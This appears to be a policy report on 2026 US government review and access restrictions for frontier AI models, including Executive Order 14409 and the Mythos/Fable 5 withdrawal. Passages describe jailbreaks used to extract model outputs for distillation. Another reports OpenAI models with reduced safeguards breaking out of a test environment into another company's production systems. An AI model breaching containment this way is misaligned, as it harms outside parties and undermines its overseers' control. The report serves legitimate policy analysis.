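# Government Restrictions on Access to Frontier AI Models: Testing Before Release and Limits to Domestic Firms

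## Frontier models, the agencies involved and the kinds of restriction

On June 12, 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw two commercial models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all customers. The order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

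It was the most drastic step in a year when the American government began to examine the most capable AI models before release and to influence who could use them. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of new models. Until that spring, his administration had mostly worked to remove rules on AI.

### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, uses a similar definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and notes that a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because the standard rises as more capable models appear. It counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders and says that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and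 Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models.

A legal rule needs a more precise definition, and the US government has tried two. A 2023 order used the amount of computing power that went into training, which a developer can estimate before it starts. Executive Order 14409 instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose measured cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

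After training, a developer has a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Most American frontier developers keep the weights on servers that they or a cloud company control. Customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can monitor use, refuse a request, close an account or turn the model off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. An order to the developer cannot recall those copies, and a user with some skill can remove their safeguards with further training. Most of the restrictions of 2026 therefore work only on models whose weights stay under the developer's control.

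These protections against misuse are called safeguards. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak gets a model to answer what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests, while a narrow one works only for a particular kind. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its stated aim with Fable 5 was to keep them either narrow or very expensive to find, and to catch the rest by monitoring, for which it began keeping customer data for 30 days. If that is right, any model's safeguards can be broken, so the useful test results are how widely they fail and how much it costs an attacker to break them.

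Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before anyone outside the developer can use it. Developers often follow it with a staged release, giving access first to a few trusted partners and later to more users. Trusted partners are organizations that may use a model before its general release, or when there is no general release.

### A ladder of controls

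Governments can intervene at several points, and the options run roughly from light to heavy.

1. Notification: the developer tells the government what it is training or about to release, and needs nobody's permission.
2. Voluntary testing: government evaluators try the model under an agreement that the developer was free to decline.
3. Mandatory testing: a law requires the evaluation, though a bad result need not block the release. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists one such bill, H.R. 6356, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
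4. Approval before release, or licensing: the release is unlawful until the government permits it.
5. Limits on users: only organizations on a list, or only people of certain nationalities, may have the model. The usual legal tool for a nationality limit is export control, which restricts sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. It can reach inside the country too, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on US soil as a "deemed export".
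6. Recall: the government makes the developer withdraw a model that people are already using.

These steps can overlap. The June 12 order was written as a limit by nationality but was in effect a recall. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides only for voluntary testing and states that it must not be read as authorizing any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress counters that a review is voluntary in name only once companies have seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Whether a control is voluntary depends partly on what happens to a company that declines, which the wording of an order does not settle.

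### Who does what

No single American agency decides on releases, and the two involved within the Commerce Department have very different powers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, tests models and is the industry's main point of contact for testing. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. CAISI works by agreement and cannot forbid anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, has the power to do so. A US official confirmed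 to Bloomberg Law that the letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline came from the Commerce Department.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence service, has the central technical role under Executive Order 14409. It helps build the classified benchmark, and its director determines which models count as covered. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that one agency both sets and applies the standard, so no outside expert can catch an error.

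The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps power plants, banks and hospitals defend theirs. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce while the administration gave more policy influence to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. At that time CISA did not have access to Anthropic's newest model, although the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it. Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool* (2026) cites a Defense One report that CISA got full access only in June.

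Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does work much like CAISI's. It tests American models with the developers' cooperation, has no power to stop a release, and publishes more of its results than CAISI does.

### From reporting duties to Mythos Preview

The first federal controls on frontier models were reporting requirements. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, in the Federal Register (2023), used the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defense, to require companies to report on their most powerful models to the Commerce Department, but it did not let the government block a model's release. Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behavior. These included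 tests of whether a model could find software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. Pending a more technical definition, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequences.

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but testing by agreement continued. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, had signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the two companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and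 left out other frontier developers. CAISI later renegotiated them, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

By May, however, the argument had changed, because on April 7 Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release generally. It was a general-purpose model that was unusually skilled at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely.

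Mythos Preview's main novelty was its ability to turn software flaws into exploits, or working attacks. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws but almost never managed to exploit them. In an experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 in a rerun. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a complete one by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named this skill as one of the main reasons for keeping the model from general release. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for it. The skill came with general progress in coding and reasoning, which suggests that other developers' models would acquire it too.

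These are a company's findings about its own product, and outsiders could check few of them at the time because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and so kept secret. The best independent evidence is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result suggests that Mythos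 Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems but doesn't show whether it can attack well-defended ones.

In April, the model failed to solve a second simulation, of an industrial plant. A month later, a newer version under the same name solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed the corporate network simulation in 6 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. An upgrade is a new version of a model, or a change to its training, tools or safeguards, that may alter what it can do. Upgrades complicate any system of review because the model in use may no longer be the one that was approved.

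### Project Glasswing

Anthropic responded in April by choosing the users itself. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to over 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software. Some accounts count only the larger group, so the total is given sometimes as 40 and sometimes as 50. The partners were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code before attackers had anything comparable. They reached it through Anthropic's servers or three commercial clouds, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. Meanwhile, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model.

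No government had ordered any of this. Anthropic had briefed American officials, but it drew up the list itself, so a private firm decided which banks, software makers and public agencies got early access. Axios reported that Cairncross and the Treasury were negotiating for wider access two weeks after the launch.

Executive Order 14409 followed on June 2. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), judged it the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The Congressional Research Service instead stressed continuity, since the order still relies on voluntary evaluation and partnership with industry. Both readings are valid, because CAISI was already testing unreleased models by agreement, but the order added a classified threshold controlled by the NSA and a role for the government in choosing the first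 users.

On the same day, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries. It also wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to release such abilities to the public, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Within ten days, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards it now considered adequate, and the government had ordered the company to shut out every foreign user.

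## Reasons for testing before release and for reserving a model for domestic firms

Governments need separate reasons for testing a model before release and for keeping it from foreigners. If a test finds that a model can hack banks and that its safeguards are easy to get around, an American criminal could misuse it as well as a Russian one. If the safeguards hold, the test gives no reason to deny access to a hospital in Lyon. A government can also have reasons to limit access by nationality that don't depend on testing, such as wanting to trade access for something else.

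### Hidden risks and other people's losses

The economic argument for testing has two premises: developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and outsiders bear much of the harm when a model goes wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that companies' internal research on their own technology can leave the public knowing far less than the companies do. Governments are outsiders too, and in Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen observes that only the labs can see what frontier models can do. Economists call the harm to outsiders an externality. For example, a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the developer. A company has only a weak private incentive to prevent such harm, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Customers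 can't correct this by choosing the safer product, because they can't tell which product is safer. So someone independent of the developer should examine the model before its public release.

That conclusion supports having an independent tester, which need not be a government, and covering every developer whose model could do serious harm. A voluntary scheme is poorly suited to this because a developer that cares little about harm to outsiders is also the most likely to decline. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, Tess deBlanc-Knowles says it is easy to imagine a company rushing a model to market instead of waiting for a federal process.

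The two leading American developers disagree about whether the tester should also be able to stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June for mandatory third-party tests and for a government power to block models with unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, the evaluator cannot block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out. The economic premises alone support testing what a model can do, but a power to block also requires the premise that some developers would release a model despite a bad result.

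Liability is the main alternative to required testing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that when the costs to others are large and well hidden, disclosure will not restore the incentive to limit them, so liability rules must do so. If courts could make developers pay for all the damage their models cause, developers would have reason to test thoroughly on their own. But investigators may never trace an attack to a particular model, and a catastrophic loss could exceed what any company can pay, so liability is weakest for the harms that worry governments most.

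The same premises also support regulating how companies develop and run models before release. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, broke into the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat this as a failure of containment and argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release and too little on how people run the models. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a drug company has to show its regulator trial plans before and during testing, whereas AI developers' duties mostly begin when they release a product. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines one remedy, in which companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later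 submit risk assessments, and in time perhaps need approval, as they already do for rocket launches.

### Mistakes that are hard to undo

Release can be hard to reverse, and testing a model first is a small burden compared with an error that nobody can undo. This applies most to open-weight models, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The argument is weaker for a hosted model, because its developer can switch it off. It still has some force because of distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of extracting significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, about five weeks after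 Fable 5 first came out. If the agencies are right, withdrawing a hosted model does not recover the data that rivals have already extracted from it.

This argument implies testing each new model and each upgrade that adds dangerous abilities, with a stricter standard for open weights. It fails when people can already download an equally capable model, because holding back another one then changes little. It also does not settle who carries the burden of proof. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) places the burden on the developer and argues that a release should go ahead only when the government can assure the public that the model is aligned and safe. Nobody yet knows how to give that assurance for a frontier model, so the rule, read strictly, would stop releases altogether.

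CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated a licensing scheme like the one for new medicines, but that parts of the White House and the industry pushed back. The administration objects that controls are also hard to undo. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in October that once the government enters a field directly, it tends to "adjust the dials" and is difficult to remove, which would slow innovation (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). When Executive Order 14409 came out, the White House also argued in a statement that overseeing all new models would chill free speech (Fortune, 2026).

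The best reply to the concern that review before release slows AI development comes from China. Every public AI service there must pass a security assessment before launch, and more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). Review has not stopped the Chinese industry, though how much faster it would have moved without review is unknown. The Chinese process also screens for political conformity, which is the concern behind the White House's point about speech.

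### What only a government knows

An intelligence agency may know which industrial controllers a foreign intelligence service has been probing, or which step in an attack that service has not yet mastered. The agency can't share this information with a company, and a tester without it may not recognize a dangerous result. If such secrets change what a test should look for, the state should run that test itself.

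According to Nguyen, the labs lack the experience to judge which threats are actionable, while security officials lack the technical depth to tell new threats from familiar ones. This argument supports a joint and fairly narrow examination by cleared staff, in fields such as cyberattack and weapons, for as long as the tests take. It does not justify special state authority over a model's general reliability. The argument would fail if the agencies had no relevant knowledge to add, or too few people able to apply it.

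Secrecy also strengthens the most serious objection to official testing, which is that it can give false assurance. A hospital that hears a model has "passed" may relax, although the test covered only certain cyber skills and could have missed some of those. Steven Tiell, another contributor to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, warns that Congress, local governments and utilities will have to act on assessments they cannot verify. Jen Roberts notes in the same collection that measuring each new model's offensive capability before its public release will give the United States an intelligence advantage. An agency that gains from this capability may have mixed motives when it judges whether to reduce it.

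Mingyan Liu, in a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, would have federally funded research centers such as MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory check the evaluation standards. These centers have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The agencies would keep the final decision, though the extra step would take time. In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, also pressed the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. An outside check addresses the tester's errors and bias, but officials would also have to say what they did not test so that the public does not trust the results too much. Fallible tests are still worth running because a bad result is informative, even if a good one proves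 little.

### A head start for defenders

The best-developed argument for limiting who gets a model is that it can give people who repair software a head start on people who attack it. A model that finds software flaws is useful to both groups, and attackers will probably have something comparable before long. If the repairers get it first and can fix the flaws in the meantime, everyone who runs the software is safer. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this "differential access" and recommended it the year before Mythos Preview. Cairncross gave the official version of the argument in September, saying that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (Starks 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*).

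A delay on these grounds should be short and end when the urgent patches are out. During the delay, access should go to those who can make the repairs. Lawfare describes a 2025 plan for small coalitions of "keystone defenders" such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which are central to the software supply chain. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, adds operators of critical infrastructure and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Linux Foundation can fix a flaw once for millions of machines, while a rural hospital mostly needs somebody to install the fix.

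The argument is most likely to fail at the patching stage. Matthew Ferren, Nguyen's co-author, writes that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders, and that many school districts and water plants are more at risk from basic lapses than from anything an AI might discover. Safa Shahwan Edwards similarly notes in the Atlantic Council collection that local authorities and infrastructure owners may get access but lack the staff to use it. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction*, Megan Stifel doubts that early access alone will make anyone patch faster. The usual reply is to give defenders more help along with early access. IAPS's *After Mythos* holds that limited access favors defenders only if agencies also share what they find quickly enough for others to patch. Without that help, the delay mainly postpones attacks until the defenders' head start ends.

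This argument does not depend on nationality. American hospitals run open-source components whose maintainers live abroad, and if a maintainer in Germany can't use the model, those hospitals wait longer for the fix. The executive order sets no nationality test for trusted partners. The best reason to start with domestic firms is that a government knows its own infrastructure operators and can help and supervise them directly. That may justify giving them access first, but it does not justify barring a foreign company that maintains software Americans use.

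### Denying a model to adversaries

The argument from denial asks for more than a delay, and it needs all of these premises:

1. A hostile state or criminal group could do more damage with the model than with the tools it already has.
2. It cannot soon get an equivalent elsewhere.
3. A limit on access would really keep the model out of its hands.

If all three are true, the government should keep the model away from such users for as long as they remain true, which could be much longer than a round of patching takes.

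The risk of copying is another reason to restrict access. Even a user who attacks nobody can collect a model's answers and train a rival on them, a practice called distillation. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused mostly China-based actors of doing this through proxy accounts and jailbreaks, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). ASIS International reported that Kratsios also said copiers can remove security protections in the process. In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and say the companies collected billions of tokens, or fragments of text. Fear of copying would justify restricting more models than fear of attack, because rivals want general reasoning and coding skill, even from models whose safeguards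 work well.

Restricting one model may not stop attackers, because they may use others. The most useful evidence on this is a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarize. On a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In 41 tasks that required working exploits for recent browser flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. So a determined attacker could already use a downloadable model against a weakly defended network, but in July the closed models were still much better at writing difficult exploits. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap between what ordinary users could get from each was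 probably smaller.

Denying access would also hinder some attackers more than others. Roberts expects the order's defensive measures to hurt ransomware gangs, which rely on slow patching, more than China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, which can go on using open models. Ferren doubts that even gangs will depend on frontier models while stolen passwords are cheaper. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that access limits cannot fully stop an adversary that steals a model, builds one or uses an open one. The reply is that imperfect limits are still useful if they make attacks slower or more expensive. This is a fair answer as long as restricted models are well ahead of open ones, but it gets weaker with each open-weight release that narrows the gap, so a limit justified this way should have a review date.

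Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and suggest that denying access backfires. They point out that China's best models drew closer to the frontier during three years of American chip controls, and that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to a majority in 2026. The timing fits their view, but it doesn't show how far China would have got with unrestricted chips. OpenRouter's customers also choose models partly on price, which has little to do with export policy.

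The denial argument does not justify excluding allies unless a model is likely to leak through them. The September advisory calls for a response that includes allied nations. If the concern is leaks, the remedy is a security standard for all users, including American ones. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorized access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

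A rule that restricts access by nationality excludes harmless foreigners while still admitting dangerous Americans. It also does little against the copying that officials describe, because the Chinese companies in the advisory use networks of intermediaries, known as transfer stations, to get around regional blocks, and a company that already hides its location is unlikely to declare its nationality. The rule would also exclude some of the developers' own staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical employees at the leading American labs are foreign-born. Some of those will have become citizens, so a ban on foreign nationals would lock out a smaller share, but it would still include many of the people who build and secure the models.

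Defenders of a nationality rule can reply that every filter is crude, that foreign governments can put pressure on their citizens, and that export law already has the necessary categories. In an emergency, a crude rule now may be better than a precise one in six months. This argument works only if a company can apply the rule quickly, and in June Anthropic could not. It also justifies the rule only until officials have a better test. Liu proposes a test in which NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. An electricity company would qualify because it runs a grid and can protect the model, so the test could admit a Canadian grid operator and reject a careless American one.

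### Scarce computing power

In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* lists security and computing power among the reasons. The argument about computing power is that the government should come first because a developer can serve only so many requests at once, each new customer takes some of that capacity, and the government's defensive work matters more than most other uses. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a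 new Anthropic problem* (2026). Outsiders could not check either claim, and Anthropic had a motive to say it had enough capacity because it was seeking customers.

Even if the officials were right, the argument would justify only reserving a share of one developer's capacity until new servers arrive. It would not justify favoring an American retailer over a French one. The government could also buy what it needs, and would then have no need to keep others out. IAPS recommends that the Department of Energy procure its own computing power for running models and negotiate access to them.

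### Access as a bargaining asset

If other countries want a model that only American firms can supply, the US government can ask for something in return. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed that Western governments agree on common AI standards in exchange for shared access (Kahn, 2026). The G7 countries discussed a scheme for trusted partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests offering the Chinese government tightly controlled access to Mythos in return for restraint.

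A government that restricts access to gain bargaining power must be willing to grant access once the other side meets its terms, whereas a government that aims to deny access must keep refusing. The bargaining argument therefore supports a restriction with stated terms, governments or vetted institutions as users, and a limit that officials can lift on the day of a deal. An unexplained ban has little bargaining value because nobody knows what would end it.

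The bargain loses its value if buyers can go elsewhere or doubt that the seller will keep its word. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the June order and advertised its borderless access. Z.ai must have built the model before the order, but the order gave it a selling point. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the ban damaged America's reputation as a reliable supplier and that the damage will be hard to undo. Allied governments have made similar complaints. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that other countries will get around any single point of control. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, which would make the offer more credible but reduce the threat behind it.

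Control over access to models can also give the government power over American companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials could use restrictions as political leverage over the industry, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that decisions about who can use the models are moving out of open politics. In *Locked Down*, an essay on growing state control of AI, Leicht describes how officials could gain this leverage without a new law. Once an agency sees every model first, it can prolong an evaluation when it dislikes a release. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real and wants skilled evaluators outside government, so that no agency can claim to be the only one able to judge models. Outside evaluators could assess most of a model's abilities, but for tests that rely on classified knowledge, they would need clearances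 from the agencies they were meant to check.

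## The voluntary review set up by Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) to design a pre-release review of frontier models within 60 days, by August 1, 2026. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST. The section, which is less than a page long, lays out the steps of a review and leaves the rules for each step to a separate document, the voluntary framework. The White House says it completed the framework by the deadline but has not published it.

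### The steps of a review

A review starts from the classified benchmark, which measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the review. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", according to the text in the Federal Register, so a developer has no right to learn why its model did or did not qualify.

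The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. The order is unclear about what the director determines. "Such a determination" follows a clause about the threshold, so on a literal reading the director decides where the threshold lies. The next subsection, however, lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a particular model is over it. Most readers, including the Washington lobbying firm BGR, take the order to give the director the final decision. On either reading, the order provides no appeal for a developer that disagrees.

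A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Those rules mainly protect the developer, because a rival or a foreign intelligence service would gain much from stealing an unreleased model. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-team results.

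The order does not specify what officials should do with their access. It sets no test that a model must pass and attaches no consequence to a bad result.

In the last step, the developer and the government together select trusted partners, who get the model early "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". The order sets no criteria for choosing them and doesn't limit their number. A separate provision directs CISA to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get covered models where appropriate.

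Section 2 of the order provides for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that checks software flaws reported by partners and coordinates patches. The White House launched it on July 14 under the name GOLD EAGLE. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit discussed below, argues that companies' willingness to share information with GOLD EAGLE depends on liability protections in a 2015 law, which had lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. At the launch, a senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a further extension.

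### When the 30 days run

Under the voluntary review, the government gets access to models up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. Many reports instead describe the window as 30 days before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, both describe the order as asking companies to share models before they reach the public.

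Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners, a group of banks and software companies, on May 1. The government could get access as early as April 1. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before general customers do, so those customers might get it in mid-May, in August or never. The total delay before public release can therefore be much longer than 30 days, or shorter, because 30 days is the maximum for the government's early access. The two descriptions match only when a developer skips the partner stage and releases the model to everyone at once.

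A developer that follows the order lets the government examine a model before giving it to any partner. Under Project Glasswing, by contrast, partners had Mythos Preview before some federal agencies did.

The window ends on a date in the developer's plans. The order gives the government no way to extend it, but also doesn't say that the developer may go ahead once it ends. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the order doesn't define when the window starts, what would justify an extension, or what happens when it expires. She proposes a fixed maximum with release as the default, and would require an agency that wanted more time to name its legal authority and give its reasons. Her proposal would replace a loose expectation with a firm deadline, but it would also put pressure on evaluators who find something worrying late in the window.

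### What section 3(c) leaves open

The review is called voluntary because of Section 3(c), under which nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for new AI models. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reads this as explicitly forbidding the "FDA for AI" that some officials had talked about in the spring, a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. That reading goes too far, because the clause does not ban such requirements and only prevents the section from being used as authority for them.

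The clause only prevents "this section", meaning section 3, from being read as authorizing a licensing system. It does not forbid such a system, so it does not bind an official who finds the necessary power in another law. It also covers only requirements to get permission for new models, not orders to withdraw models already on sale.

Section 5 widens the gap by providing that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from a statute, so the order left it intact. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company could not sue over a breach of the promise in section 3(c).

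Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export-control power against Anthropic. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions a stark contradiction of the order. The actions were hard to reconcile with the policy the order announced, but they did not violate its text.

The administration also gave up little by including the clause. Just Security points out that a president cannot create a licensing system by executive order without a statute that authorizes it. The order, unlike President Biden's in 2023, invokes no statute. So a developer that declines the review breaks no law, although it may still worry about how officials will respond.

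### From 90 days to 30

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21 in front of invited technology executives, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. The draft soon leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. It differs from the signed order mainly in the length of government access, which the draft set at up to 90 days.

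The day before the planned signing, Axios' *Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) described the draft as requiring "at least 90 days before public release". In the leaked text, 90 days was the maximum, and the period ended with release to trusted partners. Either the draft changed at the last moment or Axios misreported the maximum as a minimum.

Accounts of the cancellation differ. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. According to Gizmodo, Politico reported that the heads of the top AI companies could not attend and would have sent more junior executives, and that David Sacks had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a review could slow them down, and that a voluntary scheme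 would one day become mandatory. Lennett writes that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order overnight. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives, by contrast, had urged Trump to sign it.

Work on the text had resumed by May 24, three days after the cancelled ceremony. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a government list of records that includes a seven-page draft with that date. According to the list, the draft includes a discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law allows. The draft remains secret, so the lawyers' conclusions are not public.

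Trump signed the final version in private on June 2. BGR found two notable changes from the draft. The final order shortened the window from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the chain of consultation, which in the draft had gone directly to the director of NIST. The second change is more than a formality because it gave a role in the process to the cabinet member who also oversees export controls.

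The shorter window addressed the complaint about delay. Leading developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a 90-day review could have lasted as long as the gap between releases. The change did not address the fear that voluntary review would become mandatory, because section 3(c) had appeared word for word in the May draft. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

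Critics on both sides were still unhappy. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to influence other things, including what models may write.

### What is known of the August framework

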